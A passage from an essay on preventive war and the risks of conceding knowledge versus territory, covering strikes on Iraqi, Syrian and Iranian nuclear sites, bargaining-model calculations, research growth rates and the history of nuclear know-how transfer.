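The finding about retaliation is harder to accept as it stands. In a later chapter, *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann writes that the United States held back from bombing Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because of the military consequences, and that Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. The data set includes plans as well as attacks, so fear of serious consequences may stop states from attacking but not from planning attacks.

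Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons. He finds only occasional plans to attack states that already had them, and some Iraqi missiles that missed Dimona in 1991. This fits the prediction that the incentive to attack falls after acquisition. But a state with nuclear weapons can retaliate with them, so the pattern doesn't show that attackers held back because the rival could rebuild.

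Some cases show how short the delay can be. In 1942 British commandos failed to destroy a heavy-water plant in Norway that the Allies thought was vital to Germany's bomb programme. In November 1943 Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it and set back production by a few months. In 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying away the heavy water. The Allies were willing to keep attacking because they were already at war and one more raid added little to their burden.

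### Osirak

In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Iraq would otherwise have built several bombs.

Supporters of the raid argue that it closed off Iraq's route to plutonium and that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Critics reply that inspections and French involvement would have made it hard to divert plutonium from Osirak, and that the raid pushed Saddam Hussein to put more people and money into secretly enriching uranium. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had many nuclear facilities, and Fuhrmann notes that some escaped American bombing partly because the United States didn't know about them. So the raid didn't end Iraq's programme, but this evidence doesn't show whether the raid slowed it.

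To measure the delay, we would need to know when Iraq would have built a bomb without the raid. If the critics are right, the delay (T) may even have been negative, because an attack can make a state work harder on the weapon. But Israel lost little in the raid, so even a short delay would have made it worthwhile.

Israel's 2007 attack on a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar looks like a clearer success. North Korea had helped to build the reactor, which wasn't yet operating. Syria bulldozed the remains and doesn't appear to have built another, which is what we'd expect if it depended on foreign knowledge. But the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding difficult anyway. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility and were not close to a bomb, while Iran had at least six sites that an attacker would probably need to hit.

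### The strikes on Iran since June 2025

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme in a 12-day war, and the United States joined in by bombing Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants then known to be operating. Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* relays a Reuters report from May 2026 on American intelligence estimates of the effect. Before the strikes, analysts thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year. (This is a broader measure than breakout time, because it includes building the bomb.)

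These estimates imply a delay of three to nine months. Under the delay condition, six months is worth about 5% of the stake, so an attack would be worthwhile only if the stake were at least about 20 times the cost of the attack. An Israeli leader who believed that an Iranian bomb threatened Israel's existence could easily put the stake that high. But the estimates describe how long Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to do so. They don't predict when Iran would have made that decision, and Iran denies wanting a bomb. They also don't account for the possibility that the strikes might make that decision more likely.

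The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. Two months later, the estimate was still nine months to a year, partly because the new attacks fell mostly on conventional military targets, although Israel hit some important nuclear sites. Another reason was that the estimate depended heavily on Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which the IAEA could no longer locate, though it thought about half was in tunnels at Isfahan. An attacker that seized or destroyed the uranium might therefore gain considerably more time.

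The second war also had far worse consequences than the raid on Osirak. Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which blocked about a fifth of the world's oil supply. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026), American analysts concluded in July that the continuing strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's terms.

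Israel has also targeted the knowledge itself by killing leading Iranian nuclear scientists. LB.ua's *Reuters* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the May report, lists these killings among the factors that affect Iran's ability to build a bomb, but doesn't estimate separately how much delay they caused. Killing a scientist removes skills that documents don't fully convey. This could set a programme back a long way if only a few people have those skills, but much less if those people have already trained successors. Inkstick reports a data set in which at least four countries captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national programmes.

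LB.ua also reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials thought damage to Iran's air defences had reduced the nuclear threat, because Iran would find it harder to protect its sites. Weaker defences make the next strike easier but do not lengthen the delay it causes. Under the delay condition, repeated strikes on Iran may therefore be worthwhile even if each one causes only a short delay.

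The actual delay has already been longer than the intelligence estimates might suggest. In late October 2026, 16 months after the first strikes, Grossi told the UN Security Council that there was no evidence Iran had repaired the damaged sites (Free Press Journal, *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*, 2026). Iran may have been unable to rebuild, or it may have chosen to wait while the threat of another attack remained.

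But Grossi's inspectors can't see much. Before June 2025 they visited Iranian facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Since then, Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites, and the agency also can't account for about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect. The agency doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

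This loss of information makes repeated strikes less valuable. Suppose the attacker loses a tenth of the stake's value in each strike, and each strike delays the rival's weapon by two years. If the attacker can always see when to strike again, the series is worth 0.47 of the stake after subtracting those losses. If there is an even chance each time that the rival finishes the weapon unseen, the series is worth only 0.15. Bas and Coe describe the same problem in the American nuclear monopoly, except that here the attack itself helped create the uncertainty.

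*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the IAEA. Iran says inspectors can't return while the United States threatens further attacks, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* (2026). Rubio had said a few days earlier that military action was unnecessary because economic pressure was working, but American and Iranian forces were still exchanging fire that week. To get inspectors back on Iran's terms, the United States would have to promise not to strike again, and Iran would have little reason to believe that promise.

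## What changes when a concession grows through further research?

Further research can make a conceded weapons design more dangerous every year, without the receiver demanding anything more. A bombed weapons programme recovers through the same kind of work. This growth can't occur in Fearon's land model, where a province adds the same amount to a state's strength for as long as the state holds it. Powell's condition for war can also fail to capture it, because the condition compares today's chances with next year's, and a concession that barely matters next year may matter a great deal in ten years.

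### Looking more than one year ahead

Powell's reasoning extends easily to longer periods. State 1 is again the rising state, and p(k) is its chance of winning a war k years from now. Even if state 1 gives up the whole pie every year until then, it can then fight and get M1(k), which is worth δ^k M1(k) today. State 2 can therefore expect at most B − δ^k M1(k) from peace, where B is the value of the whole stream of pies. State 2 can get M2(now) by fighting today, so lasting peace is impossible if M2(now) > B − δ^k M1(k) for some k.

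Putting in the values of M1 and M2 gives

(1 − d)[δ^k p(k) − p] > d.

With k = 1 this is Powell's condition for a single period.

In an invented example, war would destroy a tenth of the pie (d = 0.1), δ is 0.95, and the receiver would win a war now with probability 0.20, so its odds (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) are 0.25. A conceded technology raises those odds by 30% a year, while a conceded piece of land raises them by 30% in the first year and not at all after that. The last two columns of the table give the left-hand side of the condition, which has to exceed 0.1 for war to occur.

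| Years ahead (k) | Receiver's chance with the technology | Value for the technology | Value for the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.094 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.125 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.155 | −0.009 |
| 11 | 0.82 | 0.239 | −0.054 |

A giver that looks one year ahead would see no difference between conceding land and conceding technology, but one that looks four years ahead would concede the land and fight over the technology.

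It would also fight immediately. If it took the whole pie for a year and then fought at slightly worse odds, it would average about 0.695 per year, compared with 0.72 from fighting now.

Growth of about 15% a year, instead of 30%, is enough to produce the same result with the other numbers unchanged, although the giver then has to look 14 years ahead to see the danger. But the result depends heavily on patience. If δ is 0.9 instead of 0.95, the value at 30% growth never rises above 0.083, and a peaceful deal exists.

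### Slow shifts and delayed wars

Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, analyses this problem formally. As in Powell's model, both states have complete information about each other, but power can shift over any number of periods. Krainin finds a condition for war that covers more cases than earlier ones, and concludes from it that slow shifts can cause preventive war if they persist and that a shift may cause war only after a delay.

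The 15% example illustrates Krainin's point about slow shifts, since the receiver's chance of winning rises by only about two percentage points in the first year. He sees his results as linking bargaining models to power transition theory, an older account in which the great danger comes when a rising challenger catches up with the dominant state over decades.

His point about delay matters more for concessions. In Fearon's land model, the receiver avoids war by asking for a slice small enough for the giver to accept. Suppose a receiver tries this with knowledge. It asks for knowledge that raises its chance of winning only from 0.20 to 0.21 in the first year, but the gain in its odds then grows by 30% a year.

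On the day of the demand, the value in the condition is at most 0.055 however far ahead the giver looks, so the giver concedes. Six years later the same calculation gives 0.107, and lasting peace is no longer possible. The giver still prefers to wait, because each year of peace is worth more to it than the small decline in its chances. By the tenth year the receiver's chance has reached 0.29 and is rising faster, so the giver attacks.

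Asking for less doesn't prevent the war as long as the gain keeps growing. Halving the first step only postpones the war by about two and a half years, the time the gain takes to double.

Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* argues instead that gradual growth rarely frightens anyone. The Japanese and German economies grew quickly relative to the American economy in the 1980s, but both countries chose not to build powerful militaries or nuclear weapons, and the United States never treated them as security threats. Iran's economy was, if anything, declining, but a decision to build a bomb would have transformed its position by protecting it from an American invasion.

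Japan and Germany were American allies, so they are a weak test of how a state treats a growing rival. Still, the objection is right that growth becomes military power only if a state decides to use it that way. A receiver that puts its new knowledge to civilian use may not alarm the giver, even if the knowledge keeps growing. But civilian and military research can look much the same from outside, at least in its early stages.

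### When the giver keeps researching too

In the examples so far, only the receiver improves the knowledge it gains. But the giver can also keep improving its own version, so the receiver may copy a technology and still fall behind.

Suppose the giver has a strength of 100 and the receiver 50, all of it from knowledge, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. The giver's strength grows by 30% a year. The table shows the giver's chance of winning under four assumptions about the receiver.

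| Receiver | Giver's chance just after the transfer | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets nothing, grows 10% a year | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Copies everything, then grows 10% a year | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Copies everything, then does no research | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Copies everything, then grows 30% a year | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A full copy eliminates the giver's lead. If the receiver then grows at only 10%, the giver regains its original chance of 0.67 in a little over four years, but if the receiver grows as fast as the giver, the lead never returns. The outcome therefore depends on whether the receiver also learns to do research faster, and it may learn much less about this from a finished design than from years of working beside the people who made it.

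A concession can be dangerous for the giver even if the giver will later regain its lead. If war destroys a tenth of the pie and δ is 0.95, a jump in the receiver's chance of winning from 0.33 to 0.50 within a year gives a value of 0.128 in the one-year condition, so the giver would fight rather than allow it. While the two sides are equal, the receiver could fight or extract a better deal before the giver regains its lead.

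After the transfer, the receiver becomes the declining side. It might attack while the two are evenly matched, but with these numbers it would do so only if war destroyed less than about 4% of the pie.

Transferred knowledge also goes out of date. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models researchers who divide their time between making discoveries and catching up with everyone else's, and finds that they must catch up more often when their field moves faster. The model is about individual researchers, but a state that has copied a rival's work faces a similar problem. In the table, a receiver that does no research of its own loses the whole benefit of the copy in under three years.

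Obsolescence protects the side that gave up the knowledge when the two sides' technologies compete directly, as fighter aircraft do. It offers less protection against weapons that don't need to be the best available. A nuclear bomb built to a 1940s design would still destroy a city, even if the other side had a better design.

In the reassurance case, the rising state finds it harder to compensate for its knowledge by cutting its forces when that knowledge keeps growing. If material forces and knowledge count equally in Chadefaux's formula and knowledge grows by 30% a year, the state has to cut its forces by 23% every year to keep its chance of winning constant. After five years it would have 27% of them left.

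The rising state could share its research instead. Suppose the state in the earlier example shares enough of its discoveries that its odds grow by 10% a year rather than 30%. The value in the condition then never exceeds 0.034, so a peaceful deal exists. The state would have to keep sharing for as long as its research continues, as in Stafford and Trager's deal between AI developers.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

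All of this assumes that growth continues at a constant percentage rate, as it does in Romer's model when the number of researchers stays the same. The economist Charles Jones objected in the 1990s that the number of researchers had risen greatly without growth speeding up.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort was rising substantially across various industries, products and firms while its productivity was falling sharply. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping it going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

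A formula in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) shows what is at stake:

growth rate of A = α S^λ A^(−β).

Here A is the stock of knowledge, S is research effort, and α is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up the growth of knowledge, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Multiplying the growth rate by A gives the amount of new knowledge each year, α S^λ A^(1−β).

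So knowledge compounds only if β is below 1. Suppose a receiver copies enough to double its stock and keeps the same researchers:

- If β = 0, as Romer assumed, it then makes twice as many additions each year as before.
- If β = 1, it makes the same additions as before. The copy is a fixed gain, much like a province.
- If β = 2, it makes half as many, because it has skipped the easy discoveries and now faces the hard ones.

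The evidence suggests that β varies a great deal. Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reports that transistor numbers doubled every two years, which is growth of about 35% a year when compounded continuously. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over roughly four decades, or about 7% a year. Dividing 7% by 35% gives a β of roughly 0.2 (taking λ as 1), so chip technology came close to compounding freely. Bloom and his co-authors put β at about 2.5 for the American economy as a whole, on one way of counting.

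In the next table, the receiver again has a 0.20 chance of winning. Its odds start growing at 30% a year, but now its research effort stays constant and ideas get harder to find. War requires a value above 0.1.

| β | Growth in the odds after five years | Largest value in the condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 times | 0.239 | War |
| 0.2 | 3.2 times | 0.183 | War |
| 1 | 2.3 times | 0.081 | A peaceful deal exists |
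| 2.5 | 1.8 times | 0.036 | A peaceful deal exists |

Diminishing returns also make small concessions safe again. When its effects grew without limit, the demand that raised the receiver's chance from 0.20 to 0.21 led to war after ten years. With β = 0.2, it never does, because growth slows before the gain becomes large. Compounding is therefore much more dangerous in a large concession than in a small one, unless returns hardly diminish.

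The receiver can offset diminishing returns by putting more people and money into research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which is about AI systems that speed up AI research, shows that on a path of steady growth, the growth rate of ideas equals the growth rate of research effort times λ/β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses λ = 0.75, so 100 times the effort makes research only about 30 times faster.

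With that λ, a receiver that wants to keep growing at 30% a year has to raise its effort by about 7% a year if β is 0.2, by about 42% a year if β is 1, and by more than 100% a year if β is 2.5. A state could manage 7% for decades but 42% only for a few years. To judge whether a concession will keep growing, a giver should therefore look at the receiver's research budget as well as the technology. Laboratories and test equipment matter too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that extra thinking becomes less useful without more experiments.

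Economists disagree about how to read the slowdown. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why a given research effort should be expected to produce a constant percentage growth rate. If we instead expected it to add a constant amount each year, much of the apparent decline would disappear. The question is a fair one for judging whether science is getting worse, but it matters less for war, because a state's chance of winning depends on its strength relative to its rival's. A constant absolute addition changes that ratio less and less as both sides grow.

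*Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (2024) claims that knowledge has grown linearly, and far more slowly than the number of publications. It finds that about 9% of scientific output accounts for about 91% of knowledge. The formula gives linear growth when β is 1 and effort is constant. Since effort has grown, the claim implies a β above 1, and so no compounding. But the paper measures knowledge through publications, which may be a poor guide to the few results that make a weapon work.

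A receiver's progress also depends on why the giver slowed down. If the easy discoveries run out, a receiver that catches up will slow down too. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* suggests that some of the slowdown instead comes from having more researchers, who spend more of their time keeping up with each other. A receiver with a small research community would lose less time to this, so each of its researchers could be more productive than the giver's.

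Neither explanation tells us much about a particular military technology. As Guzey notes, the 2020 paper's main contribution comes from three detailed case studies of narrow research areas, none of them on weapons. β was lowest for chips, one of the three areas.

### Land and resources can compound too

Territory can grow in value, as knowledge can, because a state can invest what its farms and factories produce. But this growth doesn't change the balance of power if every province grows at the same rate whoever holds it. At 3% a year, for example, a state with 52% of the land still has 52% of the strength after a century. Gaining land leads to further gains in relative power only if a state that holds more land also grows faster.

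Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, argue that states may fight even when they understand each other perfectly and would both gain in the short run from settling. In their account, the rewards of war compound when doing better than an opponent today means doing better tomorrow. A peaceful settlement divides what is available today, but each side gives up the chance of a permanent advantage.

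Adding growth to Powell's argument about the cost of deterrence shows how this could work. Suppose two equal states together spend 0.1 a year on arms, and a war would destroy 0.6 once and end the need to arm. If the discount factor δ is 0.8, the saving is worth 0.1 × 0.8/0.2 = 0.4 today, which is less than the war would destroy, so they stay at peace. If the winner invests what it saves, so that the annual gain grows by 10% a year, the gain is worth 0.67 and both states would rather fight. More patient states, with δ at 0.9, would fight even without growth, because the saving alone is worth 0.9.

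Fearon's offence-dominant case is another example of territorial gains that compound, since each gain makes the next one easier, so compounding can't be what separates knowledge from territory. The two differ in whether the giver loses the growth and in how the growth can be stopped. A state that cedes a productive province also loses the province's future growth, which makes the loss larger than with copied knowledge. But it may be able to retake the province, along with whatever the receiver has built there, whereas it can't take back improvements to a copied design.

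The other difference is how fast the gain grows, which is a matter of degree. A gain that grows 3% a year takes over 23 years to double, while one that grows 30% a year takes less than three. A declining state that discounts the future at 5% a year will give little weight to 3% growth, because the later gains lose value faster than they accumulate.

### Testing commitment problems in the laboratory

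The many-year condition and Garfinkel and Skaperdas's argument both imply that states are more likely to fight when they care more about the future. This is hard to check against history because nobody can measure how much a leader cares about the future. Tingley tested the idea with paid volunteers instead in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011).

He used Fearon's 1995 model. In each period, player A proposes how to divide a resource worth 1, and player B accepts or rejects. Rejection stands for war, which lowers each player's payoff by 0.2 and triggers a lottery. The winner receives the whole resource in every later period. A has a 30% chance of winning the lottery in the first period and a 70% chance from the second period on, so B is the declining side.

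The computer ended each game at random. In one treatment, the chance of another period was 0.3, and in the other it was 0.7. This probability plays the part of the discount factor. The model makes opposite predictions for the two:

- At 0.7, B can expect about 2.13 from rejecting at once. Even if A offers the whole resource in the first period, accepting is worth only about 1.56, so B should reject every offer.
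- At 0.3, B should accept any offer of at least 0.73 and A should offer exactly that, so there should be no rejections.

Tingley also chose the numbers so that B would not benefit from rejection if the game could last only two periods. B's reason to fight is that many periods of weakness might follow.

Each treatment had 36 students, in three sessions of 12. Each student played every other student in the session once, and then they all played each other again. They earned $1 per point on top of a $10 fee. The table gives the share of first-period offers that B rejected in the second round of play, when the students knew the game better.

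| First-period offers | Chance of another period 0.3 | Chance of another period 0.7 | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51% | 63% | 0.08 |
| At least 0.5 | 45% | 61% | Below 0.05 |
| At least 0.7 | 35% | 61% | Below 0.01 |

The difference is in the direction the model predicts and is largest for generous offers, which B should accept in one treatment and refuse in the other. But the effect across all offers is weak, and it didn't appear in the first round (55% rejections at 0.3 and 54% at 0.7).

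The exact predictions did much worse. Students rejected about half of all offers in the treatment where the model predicts no rejections, partly because A offered too little, on average 0.56 in the first round and 0.63 in the second. Even 0.7 is slightly less than B should accept, so many of B's rejections were sensible. In the other treatment, B accepted more than a third of the offers that it should refuse according to the model.

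Students seem to have played closer to the predictions after a lecture on repeated games. Tingley ran the 0.7 treatment with a separate group from a game theory class, some before the lecture and some after it. Those who had heard the lecture offered more when playing A. They were about 9% more likely to reject offers when playing B, but the confidence interval ran from 5% less likely to 25% more likely, so this difference could be chance.

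It's unclear how far these results apply to governments. Tingley gave the students no story about war or territory, and he says there is no obvious reason why other people would respond in the opposite way, though military officers might approach the equilibrium sooner. The students also faced a single shift of known size that would happen whatever they did. A gain that starts small and grows each year is harder for the declining side to deal with, because it has to notice the danger while the early changes still look harmless.

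## How closely does real technology match these assumptions?

An idealised design costs nothing to copy, stays with the receiver for ever and speeds up the receiver's own research. Real technology does each of these only to some extent, so we can replace the three yes-or-no features with three measures:

- the cost of copying, which is how much time, money and skilled work the receiver needs before the technology works in its hands
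- retention, which is how much the receiver can still use after the giver stops helping
- improvement, which is how fast the receiver builds on what it got.

Idealised land is at the opposite end of all three. The best evidence on where real technology falls comes from nuclear weapons, because several states tried to build them from someone else's work.

### Skill that documents don't carry

People learn tacit knowledge by practice and carry it with them, whereas explicit knowledge can go into documents or computer files. Knowing how to ride a bicycle is tacit, since most people who can do it couldn't write instructions that would let someone else do it. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) that tacit knowledge is crucial to making nuclear weapons.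 They rely on the wartime work at Los Alamos, interviews with weapons scientists and the history of how the bomb spread.

By April 1943, physicists understood the idea of an atomic bomb well enough to explain it to new recruits in five lectures. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos because the work would be too easy once the material was available. An early plan for the laboratory called for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

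MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current or retired members of American weapons laboratories. The designers said that computer simulations only approximate a real explosion, and that they relied on judgement gained from tests and years of work beside experienced colleagues. Dennis (2013) adds in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 people with this level of skill even at the height of the Cold War.

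Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress judgement. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the minority who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge. Neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have gained from saying that simulations were enough.

The history of the atomic bomb's spread is harder to interpret. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Soviet designers set out to copy it. Stalin gave the project top priority, but it still took slightly longer than the American one had. The designers' leader, Yuli Khariton, said that they had to do all the same calculations and experiments. They did save some effort, because they knew which approach had worked and so could pursue fewer at once.

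| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 1967 |

Every later programme took longer than the American one to reach its first test. But these times include producing plutonium or enriched uranium, which was often a larger task than designing the bomb. They also reflect how urgently each government wanted the bomb and how much it could spend. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that we therefore can't tell from them how long the design work alone would take.

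The case of the American laboratory at Livermore avoids the problem of materials, because the laboratory could draw on the national stock. When it opened in 1952, its staff had access to the designs and data from Los Alamos, but few of them had worked on a weapon. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed badly, and one left the tower that held the device standing. These failures are weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than they seem, because Livermore had deliberately chosen not to copy Los Alamos. The first tests in other countries all seem to have worked, which is hard to explain if only insiders can acquire the skill.

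### Can a state lose the skill?

MacKenzie and Spinardi's boldest claim is that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented". If all design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, the people with the skill would die without passing it on. Documents and old weapons might survive, but a state that wanted new weapons would have to repeat much of the original process of invention.

If this is right, a rising state that can't give up its knowledge could still offer a neighbour some reassurance by no longer practising and letting the skill fade. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole nuclear weapons complex, including its materials and institutions. But a skill that takes decades to fade would do little to reassure a neighbour worried about the next five years.

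The claim has several good replies, some of which MacKenzie and Spinardi raise. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, which governments before 1945 did not. People in civil nuclear power and conventional arms would keep some of the relevant skills alive. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that a state willing to take short cuts might build a crude weapon reasonably quickly, as South Africa to some extent did.

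Skills can also be built into machines. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician who could make it work, but laboratories can now buy a machine that does it. If weapons skills go the same way, copying weapons will get easier even if experienced designers never teach beginners.

MacKenzie and Spinardi respond with the case of Iraq, which bought a great deal of advanced equipment from Western companies. It began its programme in the mid-1970s and still had no bomb in 1991, partly because it lacked skilled staff. The difficulty of enriching uranium also slowed it, so the case supports their argument only moderately. Dennis's conclusion seems about right: a state without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but the lack of it is unlikely to stop the programme.

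### Britain after 1946

Britain had unusually close access to the American bomb. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Britain, helped show in 1940 that a bomb was feasible. More than 20 members of a British mission later worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended this cooperation. Under an earlier agreement, the British had left their written records in America. When Britain began its own project in 1947, former members of the mission helped compile a working manual from memory, hoping to copy the American bomb without repeating all the work.

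MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the British could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but knew much less about how to make some of them. Their knowledge of how to work with plutonium was "sketchy", and they had to repeat experiments because they no longer had the detailed results. They also changed the design, at first because they thought it was unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete bomb on board.

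Britain tested its bomb in October 1952, about six years after the cut-off and five years after starting its own project. In 1944, planners had expected to need fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons. Other parts of the British state were reluctant to release good people, and Britain had less to spend on producing plutonium, so some of the delay had nothing to do with skill.

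Britain therefore faced a high cost of copying, but it kept almost all the knowledge it gained, because the United States could stop teaching British scientists but couldn't take back what they had learned.

### China after 1960

*Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012) uses Chinese and Russian archives to trace two stages of Soviet help to China's nuclear program. In October 1954 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to help with peaceful nuclear energy. The Soviet Union provided a research reactor and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator), helped search for uranium and trained Chinese scientists. From 1957 it also helped with enriching uranium, extracting plutonium, designing warheads and building missiles.

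Khrushchev gave this help in return for political support. Shen and Xia argue that he needed Mao Zedong's backing in the power struggle after Stalin's death, and rewarded Mao again for standing by him in 1957. In 1958 China shelled the island of Jinmen, off Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. Khrushchev began to fear that Mao was too belligerent to have nuclear weapons, and by then he needed Mao's support less.

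In June 1959 the Soviet Union decided not to send China a model atomic bomb it had promised for teaching. By August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear specialists had left. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the two weapons designers among them had told the Chinese very little. One description of such visitors was "mute monks who would read but not speak". The two designers shredded their papers before leaving, but the Chinese could still read the pieces.

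China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, more than five years after the Soviet Union withheld the model and just over four years after the specialists left. Many projects had stalled because essential equipment hadn't arrived, designs were incomplete or the Chinese lacked the expertise to continue. The effort involved several hundred thousand people. Shen and Xia conclude that the cut-off may have slowed China considerably, but came far too late to stop it and may even have made Mao more determined.

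It's unclear how much time the earlier help saved. Soviet leaders and scientists claimed that it saved at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects that figure and argues that foreign help held China back in the longer term. Both positions seem too strong. France reached its first test in about five years without copying anyone, so a saving of 15 years looks implausible even for a poorer country. But Soviet help did give China much of its nuclear industry. China also had other sources of skill, including the physicist Qian Sanqiang, who, according to the Nuclear Museum, came home in 1948 after more than a decade in France.

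China's experience weakens the case for delivering a technology in stages and withholding the last part. The Soviet Union withheld the finished model, but only after training people who could manage without it.

Libya is a contrasting case. Dennis notes that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but doubts that anyone there could have used it. Had the system arrived, Libya would have depended on its supplier for all the necessary skills. A supplier can withdraw such help more easily than a state can retake land it has given up.

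### Copying modern weapons

Many scholars of international relations have assumed that rising states enjoy an "advantage of backwardness" because they can use the leader's research without paying for it. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this advantage has largely disappeared for advanced weapons. Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but China has struggled to upgrade its fighters to rival American ones. They attribute the difference to an exponential rise in the complexity of weapons, which means imitation no longer saves time or money.

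Complexity might matter so much because small errors add up. If a copier gets each subsystem right 99% of the time, and the weapon works only if every subsystem does, a weapon with ten subsystems works about 90% of the time and one with 100 only about 37%. This exaggerates the problem, since real weapons have back-ups and engineers can fix faults, but the standard is still very high. In *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019), Gilli and Gilli point out that even a 0.1% chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with one engine, and that China's industry lagged in engines and aerospace software.

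Their argument is partly a response to fears about spying. Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, worried that theft over computer networks could deprive the United States of its technological advantage. Gilli and Gilli replied in The Washington Post that such worries were exaggerated. Stolen files are explicit knowledge, and a thief still has to develop the skills and industry to use them.

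Critics doubt that complexity explains as much as this. *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019), a reply to Gilli and Gilli, notes that they say little about the arms trade, through which states willingly share technology. It also argues that export controls and patents slow China down. If so, part of the difficulty comes from laws that governments could change. A state that concedes a technology would presumably lift its own controls on it.

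The comparison is also open to doubt. Imperial Germany was already a leading industrial country when it copied the *Dreadnought*, while China started much further behind the United States, so the two cases differ in more than the complexity of the weapon. The Soviet and British bomb projects also suggest that, even in the 1940s, copying a difficult weapon could take longer than inventing it.

CNAS (2019), an American think tank, warned that China might match American military technology, which the Soviet Union never did. This fits Gilli and Gilli's argument, because a state can catch up through its own research even if copying saves it very little. A copier also may not need to match the best version if it can build many more of a slightly worse one.

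Gilli and Gilli's argument is about the most advanced weapons, while Dennis's example of skills moving into machines is about techniques that have had time to become routine. Both can be right, so a state that concedes a technology should expect it to be hardest to copy when it is new and easier later, including for states that were not party to the deal.

### Ceded land can change too

Land also fits its idealised type imperfectly, because an army can fortify a hill that it has gained.

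In the earlier example of a possibly hostile receiver, the giver could spend 0.1 trying to retake its land, which was worthwhile if the chance of success was at least one in three. Suppose success is certain at first, but the receiver's fortifications reduce the chance by 20 percentage points a year. After three years the chance is 40%, and after four it is 20%, too low to justify an attempt. A giver that discovers the receiver's hostility only after four years is no better off than if it had shared knowledge.

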